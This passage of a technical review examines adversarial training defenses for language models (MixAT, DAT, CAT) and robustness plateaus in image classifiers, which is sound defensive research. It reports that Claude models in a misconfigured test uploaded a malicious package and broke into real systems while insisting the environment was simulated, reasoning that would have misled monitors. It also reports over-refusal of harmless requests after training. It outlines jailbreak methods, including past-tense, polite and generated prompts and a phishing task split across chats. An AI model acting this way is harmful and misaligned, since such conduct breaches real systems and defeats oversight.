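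Training on rewrites alone has almost the opposite weakness to CAT. On Zephyr, it cut the success rate of PAP to 2.5% and TAP to 5%, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time and human-written jailbreaks 57.5%. AutoDAN was an exception, at 2.5%. Each method protects mainly against attacks similar to those it trains on, and neither does well when the attacker can choose any of these attacks.

To measure the effect of training inside the ball, Dékány and colleagues trained one version of Zephyr entirely on perturbed rewrites, so it differs from the "rewrites only" model only in the perturbations. The perturbations cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, that of human-written jailbreaks from 57.5% to 10%, and the best-of-all ASR from 77.5% to 12.5%. The share of XSTest requests answered hardly changed, from 94.0% to 93.6%. This is the best evidence that training inside the ball protects against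 text outside it for some reason other than excessive refusal, but it comes from a single model, with one training run of each kind.

Combining the two methods within each example also works better than alternating between them. In a variant called DualAT, each batch contains either unperturbed rewrites or perturbed plain requests, never perturbed rewrites. Dékány and colleagues compared the two on Zephyr at nine proportions of rewrites, and MixAT had the lower best-of-all ASR at eight of them. At 20% rewrites, MixAT's ASR was 20% and DualAT's was 72.5%. The perturbations seem to strengthen what the model learns from a rewrite. Neither smoothing around the plain request nor simply adding the effects of two defenses would explain this.

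The attack also has to be recomputed as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues computed all the perturbed examples in advance on the original model, the best-of-all ASR rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3.

MixAT takes no more compute than CAT. Training Zephyr took 8 processor-hours with MixAT and 13 with CAT, because MixAT needs fewer training steps. CAT with the same short schedule still had a best-of-all ASR of 75%, so the shorter training doesn't explain MixAT's greater robustness. MixAT is still weakest against GCG, which succeeds 22.5% of the time on Llama 3 and 40% on Mistral. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with perturbed GCG prompts cut the rate on Llama 3 to 2.5%, but made training take almost eight times as long.

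Zhang and colleagues later retrained MixAT and added WARDEN's weighting of hard examples. The average attack success rate fell from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama 3. These figures don't cover attacks that reword the request.

Along with making the models more robust, MixAT made most of them less useful. Llama 3 with MixAT refused 60% of XSTest's harmless requests, more than with CAT, and its conversation score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. Refusal rates also varied a lot by chance. Three training runs of MixAT on Zephyr had the same best-of-all ASR of 12.5%, but the share of XSTest requests they answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. A developer could therefore train several models and, among those that are equally robust, keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests.

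## Which harmful behaviors does no ball around a known prompt contain?

MixAT protects more of the space of harmful prompts than CAT by putting balls around rewrites of each request, but every ball still surrounds a prompt that somebody has already written or generated. This restriction is useful for an image classifier because the right answer is known everywhere in the ball, but for a language model the benefit is smaller and the restriction matters more.

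### Two kinds of requirement

An image classifier with adversarial training has to satisfy

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

A person labels the picture x once, and the label y holds for every perturbed version. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call this label invariance. They contrast it with output safety, which is what developers want from a chatbot. Let h(y) be 1 if a text y is harmful and 0 if not. The requirement is then

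h(f(x)) = 0 for every prompt x

This condition covers any prompt that could trigger a harmful answer, with no fixed center or radius. A prompt's distance from other prompts is weak evidence of whether it could trigger one. Replacing "my" with "her" in "How do I get into my email account?" turns the question into a request for help with a crime. A Zulu translation of the altered question may share no tokens with it but still asks for the same thing.

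### The same complaint about images

Researchers had already criticized the norm ball on similar grounds in computer vision. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would need to keep their changes small. They sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit:

- a version of a given input that nobody can tell from the original;
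- any version of a given input that keeps its content, such as a pirated boxing match with the picture cropped;
- any input that looks normal to a human observer;
- any input that carries a certain content, such as a spam email with its advertisement;
- anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

The norm ball comes closest to the first case, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real example of that case. The standard example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it, but they pointed out that such an attacker could just knock the sign over. A person writing a jailbreak is near the other end of the list, since any prompt will do if the model's answer is harmful.

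Gilmer and colleagues also showed that robustness within a small ball can offer little protection against larger changes. The best defense for handwritten digits at the time, by Mądry and colleagues, withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels next to it unchanged, the defended network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which typically fooled the network within six tries. The digits remained readable in both tests. A larger radius would not have helped, because a ball big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits.

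In the paper's simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses against small perturbations made this easier because they increased the error rate on clean images. But for language models, the closest equivalent is to ask a harmful question plainly many times, and adversarial training usually makes that attack less successful. The extra errors it causes are mostly refusals of harmless requests, which inconvenience users but don't help an attacker.

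Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any picture, not just one within a ball around a known image. The model must classify the picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers win if all the human judges agree on what the picture shows and the model confidently chooses the other label. A single such error breaks the defense. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on 80% of a set of clean images.

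Without a ball, there is no nearby labeled image to copy a label from, so people have to look at every submission. The contest is also limited to a question with clear answers, and Brown and colleagues threw out any image on which the labelers disagreed.

A chatbot's situation is closer to this contest than to the norm ball. Refusing is a form of abstaining, and tests with harmless requests serve the same purpose as the clean images. But harmfulness is often a matter of degree, and researchers can't exclude the unclear cases, because users and attackers will ask about them.

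### Tense, language and politeness

Some rewordings get past safety training without any optimization. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) studied one of the simplest, which turns a request for instructions into a question about how people did something in the past. They attribute the failures to training data that contains few refusals of these questions. When they added examples to the fine-tuning data, models learned to refuse such questions.

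The past tense also makes it harder to decide how a model should respond. A history student could ask how people made petrol bombs in 1940, and a good answer might describe the war without giving a recipe. Whether the exchange is harmful depends on the answer, so the question alone can't be correctly labeled harmful or harmless.

Translation is a less clear case. Hu and colleagues list it among the simple rewordings that defeat trained models, particularly when the target language has little training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that refusal training carries over well between languages but badly between tenses. They suggest that a model represents the same concept similarly across languages but has to distinguish between tenses. These claims can both be true if refusal carries over to widely used languages but not to rare ones.

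A norm ball around a known prompt does not contain the same request in another tense or language, because either change replaces tokens and usually alters the prompt's length.

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a similar problem with politeness. The harmful requests used in training are mostly commands, such as "Give instructions for...". In chats, the trained models tended to refuse requests phrased this way but answer politer versions. For example, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to explain how to build a bomb but complied when asked politely. The model had apparently learned to react partly to the grammar of the request.

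To measure this, they rewrote the harmful test requests politely. The results are less alarming than the example:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 15% | not tested |
| Zephyr 7B | 52.5% | 0% | not tested |

The R2D2 model, also based on Mistral, complied with 12.5% of the polite requests. CAT reduced compliance with these requests on every model tested, and only Gemma with CAPO complied more often than before. Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful answers that the automatic judge had marked as safe, so the true rates are somewhat higher. On the Mistral model with CAT, politeness alone was a much weaker attack than PAIR.

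### Training on prompts that a model generates

Hu and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Adversarial training tries to minimize the robust risk, which is the worst-case loss in the ball, averaged over prompts and answers. Ideally, the average would cover all the prompts that could lead to harmful answers in natural language, but in practice it covers a training set of perhaps a hundred requests. The attack may miss the worst perturbation around a training prompt, or the training prompts may poorly represent the prompts that matter. Research on adversarial training has concentrated on finding the worst perturbation, δ, but Hu and colleagues think the choice of prompts now causes more of the failures.

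Harmful prompts can be data-specific or model-specific. A data-specific prompt is one that would naturally precede a harmful answer in human text. Such a prompt tends to work on many language models because they learn from much the same text. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, exploits a quirk of one model and rarely works on others.

Generating many data-specific prompts requires working backwards from a harmful answer to the prompts that might have led to it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is built to predict answers from prompts. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can keep an answer y fixed and fill in the prompt x before it, which amounts to sampling from p(x | y).

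*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) introduced this as an attack. The prompts read like ordinary text, and the attacker needs no access to the target model. With 100 generated prompts per request, the attack succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 13%, and GCG suffixes made on a Llama model succeeded on 4%.

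Hu and colleagues turned the attack into a training method, distributional adversarial training (DAT). It works as follows:

1. For each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, take the harmful answer and generate 1,000 prompts that could precede it.
2. Try each prompt on the model to be trained, let a judge score the answers, and keep the 16 prompts with the most harmful results. This gives 1,600 training prompts.
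3. Train on these prompts with continuous attacks on their embeddings, as in CAT.

The objective is

L = E [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where y is the harmful answer, r is a refusal, and the average runs over the harmful answers and the prompts generated for them. The last term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the original model, p₀.

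A theorem in the paper bounds the error from using generated prompts instead of natural ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most ε in total variation, then the robust risks differ by at most 2Mε. Total variation is a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The theorem is correct but guarantees little, so the case for DAT rests on the experiments. Two averages of numbers between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M, so the theorem is useful only if ε is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues don't measure ε. The loss in their objective is unbounded unless clipped, and they removed even the soft cut-offs that CAT uses. The theorem also concerns the full range of prompts the generator could produce, whereas training uses 16 per request, chosen because they worked on one particular model.

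### Results

The table shows attack success rates (ASR) for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from another dataset, JailbreakBench. "Repeated asking" means sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request, and "generated prompts" means 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. The best-of-all ASR covers all five attacks.

| Method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated asking | Generated prompts | Best-of-all | XSTest answered |
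|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

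With 100 requests, the drop from 77% for MixAT to 36% for DAT is far too large to be chance. The gap between them was wider on Qwen2.5 14B, where the best-of-all rates were 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT.

As with MixAT, the choice of prompts and the perturbations around them protect against different attacks. Training on the generated prompts without perturbations protected well against other generated prompts, but best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding the continuous attack's perturbations reduced that rate to zero. CAT also stopped best-of-N completely, but it stopped hardly any of the generated prompts.

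Two further experiments varied the training prompts. As the number per request rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts of each thousand instead of the 16 most effective, the rate was 61%. One good prompt per request thus protected slightly better than 16 bad ones. (The 22% is for what the paper describes as the same setup as in the table, which gives 32%. A difference of ten points between the two suggests that results vary noticeably from run to run.)

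DAT reduces helpfulness about as much as other adversarial training does. Llama 3 answered 66.0% of the XSTest requests before training and 46.4% after either DAT or CAT. On Qwen, the rate fell from 74.8% to 46.4% after DAT, 54.4% after CAT and 38.8% after MixAT. These rates can't be compared with those in the MixAT paper, where the original Llama 3 answered 98%, so the scoring must have been different. The high rate for circuit breakers isn't informative either, because that training used XSTest itself. Hu and colleagues also varied the penalty strength and the number of attack steps, and at any given level of helpfulness DAT resisted generated prompts better than CAT or MixAT did.

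### A ball with an infinite radius

DAT has no norm ball in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues set the radius to ten million for both DAT and their version of CAT, so they would have one fewer setting to tune. Only the number of steps limits the attack. It takes 20 steps on Llama, or 40 for DAT on Qwen, with a step size of 0.1. If the steps follow CAT's rule, no entry of an embedding can move by more than 20 × 0.1 = 2 on Llama, a limit far too loose to keep the embedding near its token.

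When the goal is output safety, the part of the loss that makes a harmful answer less likely is justified at any distance from the original prompt. The attack searches for vectors that make the model write that specific answer, and the model shouldn't write it whatever the vectors represent. If the goal were label invariance, training against an attack with no distance limit would make no sense, because the attacker could turn any prompt into any other.

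The part that rewards a refusal is harder to justify. It assumes the model should refuse at the perturbed point, which is plausible near a harmful prompt but less so far away. Training a model to refuse at points that resemble no harmful request could be one reason it refuses so many harmless requests. Comparing XSTest results with and without a finite radius would test this, but Hu and colleagues did not report this comparison.

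### Does the advantage depend on one attack?

The attack on which DAT's results differ from those of the other methods uses the same technique that generated DAT's training prompts. The model had not seen the test prompts, whose harmful requests come from different datasets than those used in training, but it had trained on 1,600 prompts of the same type. If the technique produces prompts in a recognizable style, the model could have learned to refuse that style.

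Leaving out the generated prompts removes most of DAT's advantage on Llama. The other four attacks succeeded against CAT on 4, 13, 0 and 0 of the 100 requests, so together they succeeded on 13 to 17, depending on the overlap. The same calculation gives 8 to 18 for DAT and 4 to 10 for MixAT. By this measure, DAT is about as robust as CAT, and MixAT may be more robust than both.

The experiment with ineffective prompts is some evidence that style doesn't explain everything. Those prompts came from the same generator, so if recognizing the generator's style were enough, a model could have learned to do that from them too. They did seem to help a little, since the attack succeeded on 61% of requests, compared with 88% for CAT, but the effective prompts helped far more. Testing DAT with rewrites from an unrelated source would be more convincing.

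Hu and colleagues motivate the method with past-tense questions and translations, which would be obvious test cases, but they report no results for either. Lüdke and colleagues attacked other defended versions of Llama 3 with 2,000 prompts per request from a newer diffusion model. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests against LAT, 100% against circuit breakers and 88% against MixAT. The comparison did not include DAT.

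The success rate also depends on how many prompts the attacker tries. If 0.05% of the generated prompts work for a given request, the chance that at least one works is 40% after 1,024 prompts and 63% after 2,000. DAT's 32% is therefore specific to the number of prompts tried, and an attacker who tried more would probably succeed more often.

The judge also affects the measured attack success rate. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with human raters and found that the judges overstated attack success by up to 213%. At that extreme, a true rate of 10% would appear as 31%. With 1,024 answers per request, a judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful would count 64% of requests as broken even if every answer were harmless, assuming its errors are independent.

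Some of the 88% for CAT could come from such errors. But Lüdke and colleagues scored their attacks at a range of thresholds, and the generated prompts did best overall on all six models. Natural-sounding prompts do seem to be a weakness of CAT, LAT and MixAT, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Harm spread over several prompts

So far, each harmful answer has followed from one prompt, which a developer could in principle add to the training data. In a multi-turn attack, the harm builds up over a conversation, and the last message may be just "Can you say more about the third step?" A model that learned to refuse everything near that sentence would also refuse ordinary follow-up questions. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, often got past circuit breakers in this way.

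The ball can mathematically be put around an entire conversation, since the model receives it as one long prompt. But the developer then needs harmful conversations to train on, and there are far more ways to lead up to a request than to word it. Current training data doesn't cover those lead-ups. Xhonneux and colleagues cut their training texts off at 256 tokens and Hu and colleagues at 128, both too short for most conversations.

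An attacker can also divide a task among separate conversations. Suppose someone asks for a polite notice about a change to a bank's website, then opens a new chat and asks for a program that sends an email to every address in a spreadsheet. A third chat helps them build a login page. Each answer is something that many people need for honest reasons, but together they make up most of a phishing campaign. In the notation used above,

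h(y₁) = h(y₂) = h(y₃) = 0, but h(y₁, y₂, y₃) = 1

No ball around any of these prompts contains a harmful behavior, because the model should answer all three. DAT's wider choice of prompts doesn't help either, because its training distribution includes only texts with a harmful answer and so excludes all three by definition.

Gilmer and colleagues anticipated this type of case. They assumed that an attacker needs the system to make an error, and said that the adversarial game may be missing something important about security if the attacker can succeed more easily without one. A defense would have to connect the conversations, for example by monitoring an account over time. Training a model to respond better to single prompts can't do that.

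### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An AI agent, which uses software tools over many steps, can also do damage when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. It had described three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

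All four happened during tests of hacking ability. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected the model to the real internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite a lot of evidence to the contrary.

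Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with the evidence changed. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue the task.

Unlike a jailbreak, the prompt here was a legitimate test, and uploading the package would have been harmless if the environment had really been simulated. The same prompt and output can therefore be acceptable in one environment and a crime in another. A harm function h(y) that takes only the output text as input can't distinguish these cases. It would also need the state of the world, and in these runs evidence of that state came from the results of the model's own actions, hours after it read the prompt.

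The incidents are only partly an example of harm without an attacker, because the task was to attack something and the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Still, no one was searching for a prompt that would make the models break into real companies, and tests before release had not revealed this behavior. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had conflicting signs of whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope.

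Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. In a separate test, Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning. This approach is broadly similar to what Hu and colleagues did with prompts, since both widen the range of situations in training.

Perturbing the activations could conceivably help here too. A developer could search for perturbations that make an agent ignore signs that its surroundings are real, then train it to stop anyway. Targeted LAT would need an example of the bad behavior, and the published transcript of the Mythos 5 incident now provides one. But the LAT experiments described earlier involved single answers, and it's unclear whether the effect would last through a run of many hours.

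### The ball as one tractable part

Defenders of the norm ball can reply that nobody meant it to cover all of this. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote in 2018 that the 2014 work on adversarial examples treated small perturbations as a toy problem. The ball made evaluation easy, because every point in it has the same label as the center, and the hope was that solutions would carry over to harder problems. They judged that the solutions had not carried over, and that the best methods optimized directly for robustness within the ball and did little against other kinds of attack.

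Results are better for language models, where training on perturbed embeddings also helps against text outside the ball, such as GCG suffixes. Without this training, DAT fails against best-of-N. A method can be worth using even if it doesn't handle every attack, especially if it takes little compute.

Ease of evaluation is a weaker reason to use norm balls for language models than it was for images. Brown and colleagues needed people to label each image from outside the ball, whereas an automatic judge can score a chatbot's answer to any prompt. These judges make many mistakes, but they let researchers test far outside the ball, as most work on language models does. They are less useful for harmful tasks split into parts, where a judge would correctly pass each answer as harmless, and for agents, where the agent's own account may mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that monitors reading the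 model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

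## Do language models meet the plateau seen in image classifiers?

Image researchers have spent about nine years trying to make classifiers robust to perturbations within one particular norm ball, and their best score has levelled off well below 100%. Language models have no comparable record. Whether their robustness will plateau too depends on what slowed progress on images, and some of the possible causes may not apply to text.

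### The record on CIFAR-10

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. RobustBench, the public leaderboard described in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures they still classify correctly under attack. Every classifier faces the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, some of which don't need access to the network's internals.

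The leaderboard doesn't accept classifiers that make random choices or run an optimization at test time. Huang, Chen and Lin explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that attackers who adapt to such defenses often break them, so testing them properly takes more work.

| Year | What changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, no defense | 94.8% | 0% |
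| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra pictures | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million computer-generated pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | A better balance of network size and data | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | A modification after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

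The record rose by about 22 points between 2017 and October 2020, but by only 9 more points up to June 2024.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the last step in *MeanSparse* by modifying the previous record holder without retraining it. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the hidden layers over the training pictures. The modified network replaces any value close enough to its channel's mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. Small variations around the mean carry little information about what a picture shows, but an attacker can exploit them. The replacement also makes the gradient zero for those values, so some of the gain of 1.6 points could come from weaker attacks rather than a stronger classifier. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including attacks that don't use gradients.

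In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel found that this classifier was still in first place and that the leaderboard had no model from later than 2024. (One caption in the paper gives the highest robust accuracy on this test as 64%, but the text gives 75.28%, as do Amini and colleagues.) Newer work has not beaten the record. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.0% by training a classifier to match the internal representations of an image generator. Its clean accuracy was 95.1%, which is higher than the record holder's but 4.4 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier.

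"Plateau" can mean several things here. Robustness may peak during a training run and then fall. It may keep improving with larger networks and more data, but so slowly that further gains are impractical. Or the norm ball may contain images that no classifier should be expected to label correctly.

### Robustness that peaks during training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) found that training an image classifier for longer can make it less robust. In ordinary training, performance on new pictures usually keeps improving even after the network has memorized its training pictures. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the share of test pictures that PGD could make the network misclassify fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100 (the hundredth pass through the training data). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked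 training pictures kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting.

The effect was much larger on ImageNet, which has bigger photographs and many more classes. When Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released model, its error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Some of the apparent progress on CIFAR-10 came from stopping training early. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training early, it did as well as TRADES, whose reported error of 43.4% under attack had looked like a big improvement on PGD training. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. On RobustBench, their early-stopped PGD classifier has a robust accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 44.0% for the original PGD classifier from 2017, though it is also a wider network.

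Several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights and blending pictures, did no better than early stopping alone. Larger networks were more robust, but they too got worse after their peak. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra pictures labeled by another classifier, which cut the error to 40.2%. Later records also relied heavily on extra pictures.

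One could test for robust overfitting in a language model by running CAT for much longer than usual and saving the model at regular intervals. One would then run the same attack, at a fixed radius, on each saved version, using both the training requests and new ones. If the model were robustly overfitting, its loss under attack would keep falling on the training requests while rising on the new ones.

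Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained language models as text classifiers against GCG suffixes. The models kept becoming more robust on new examples with more rounds of adversarial training, and the attack success rate eventually fell below 5% for models of every size. But each round added 200 newly attacked examples, so the models had less opportunity to memorize a fixed set than they would with CAT.

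The *MixAT* experiments on Zephyr give weak evidence that CAT doesn't overfit at its usual training length. The best-of-all ASR was 75% after a short training run and 70% after the usual longer one. However, the difference is only two requests out of 40, and comparing two training lengths would not reveal a peak in robustness between them.

There is reason to expect robust overfitting in language models too. A shortage of data seems to make it worse, and some language model defenses train on about a hundred harmful requests, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses 50,000 pictures. But the language model runs are short. R2D2 trained for 500 steps with eight harmful examples each, or 4,000 in total, whereas the image classifiers had seen about five million examples when their robustness peaked. Such short runs may amount to early stopping, even if nobody chose their length for that reason.

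### Slow returns to scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger networks and more data could take CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

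N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for the data it had trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the old one. A larger run then set the record of 73.7%.

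Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times as many as their best classifier needed. This would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

The 90% is a rough estimate because the forecast extends so far beyond the experiments. It also assumes the same training method and type of network. Amini et al. and Huang et al. achieved their improvements by changing the method, which the formula doesn't cover.

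For a language model, the equivalent experiment would vary the model's size, the number of harmful requests and the strength of the training attack, then check whether the fitted curve levels off above zero. Howe and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly trained for tasks such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. Their attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the text, so they tested robustness to discrete attacks, not to norm-bounded perturbations.

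Increasing size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Chat models that had to refuse harmful requests did become more robust with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because developers had given these models safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

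Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round takes more. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was less than 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. An attacker who can match every increase in the defender's computation will therefore succeed more and more often against a model of fixed size.

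However, larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favor. If this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This too is an extrapolation, and straight lines on logarithmic axes over a limited range can't show whether robustness would level off later. Howe and colleagues also point out that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples, and that training on perturbed embeddings or activations, as CAT and LAT do, might give the defender a better slope.

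The experiments did show one plateau. Further training stopped helping sooner the less an attack resembled the one used in training. Models trained on suffixes also resisted BEAST, another suffix attack, and this resistance showed no sign of levelling off. When the attack instead inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, but some small ones stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, the training did not reliably help models of any size.

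There is little evidence on how scale affects the robustness of chatbots trained on perturbations inside the ball. MixAT's best-of-all ASR was 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 7.5% on a 32-billion-parameter one. The drop is encouraging, but two model sizes and 40 requests are far too few to establish a scaling law.

### More computation before answering

A model can also use more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning at length before it replies. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this reliably improves robustness. Using more computation per answer would be a different way to get past the plateau, because the extra computation comes after training.

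Experience with images calls for some caution. Some defenses use an image generator to remove adversarial noise from a picture before classifying it. According to Huang and colleagues, these defenses rely on randomness, and attacks that accounted for it could get past them. Another defense classified pictures by an image generator's internal representations, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack accounted for the randomness.

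Reasoning models also usually sample their output randomly, so they would break RobustBench's rules for image classifiers. A fair test would need an attack that targets the reasoning as well as the final answer. Longer reasoning doesn't remove a perturbation from the prompt, and the model can still attend to that perturbation at every step. In Fort's experiments, vectors perturbed without a size limit still had some control over the output after 2,000 tokens of unrelated text.

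### A limit set by the ball

The forecast of 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to ask whether any classifier could do better. They took the 2,629 attacked test pictures their best network had misclassified and showed them to three people and GPT-4. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the right answer, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing another animal in a picture labeled "horse". The rest were too ambiguous to recognize.

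A change of 3% per pixel can have this effect partly because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the attacker can change every pixel in a coordinated way. The effect also depends on the attacked network. An ordinary classifier relies partly on patterns that people can't see, so an attacker can fool it without altering the visible object. A robust classifier relies more on the shapes that people use, so fooling it often means changing those shapes. Earlier research also found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people.

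If people correctly classified every attacked picture that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the forecast, but it is weaker support than it looks, for two reasons. First, all three people belonged to the research team. Second, the attack caused only part of the 9.5-point shortfall from perfect accuracy. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, which implies that they got about 11% to 15% of the clean versions wrong. Those errors account for about 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points.

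Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while human accuracy rises to 96.5%. The norm ball therefore explains some of the plateau but not most of it.

For a language model, the equivalent question is whether a perturbed harmful request keeps its meaning. One could ask the model to restate the request and have people judge the restatement, but the attack might distort that too.

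Part of the answer is that the radii in CAT are usually too small to create a conflict between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one differ in a single token. If the balls around them overlap, the model can't both refuse and help at a point in the overlap. This happens only if the radius is at least half the distance between the two embeddings. Even a token's nearest neighbor is typically at least 1.0 embedding lengths away, so an overlap usually requires a radius of at least about 0.5. The radii in CAT are a fifth of that or less.

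This makes it unlikely that CAT has reached a limit of this kind, but doesn't rule it out. The ball around a photograph of a horse is also very unlikely to contain a photograph of a deer, yet it can contain a picture that people take for a deer. The one Gemma model that lost all its ability on MMLU under strong training shows that robustness can destroy usefulness, but not that the requests in its ball had changed meaning. The question is even more open for hidden layers, because nobody has made a similar estimate of how far apart harmful and harmless requests are relative to the radius.

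### Exponential misalignment

A 2026 explanation of the plateau concerns the inputs a network accepts as examples of a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the possible images that a classifier labels as, say, "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then estimated in how many directions the samples vary:

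d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the variance is equal in 50 directions and zero in the rest, d is 50.

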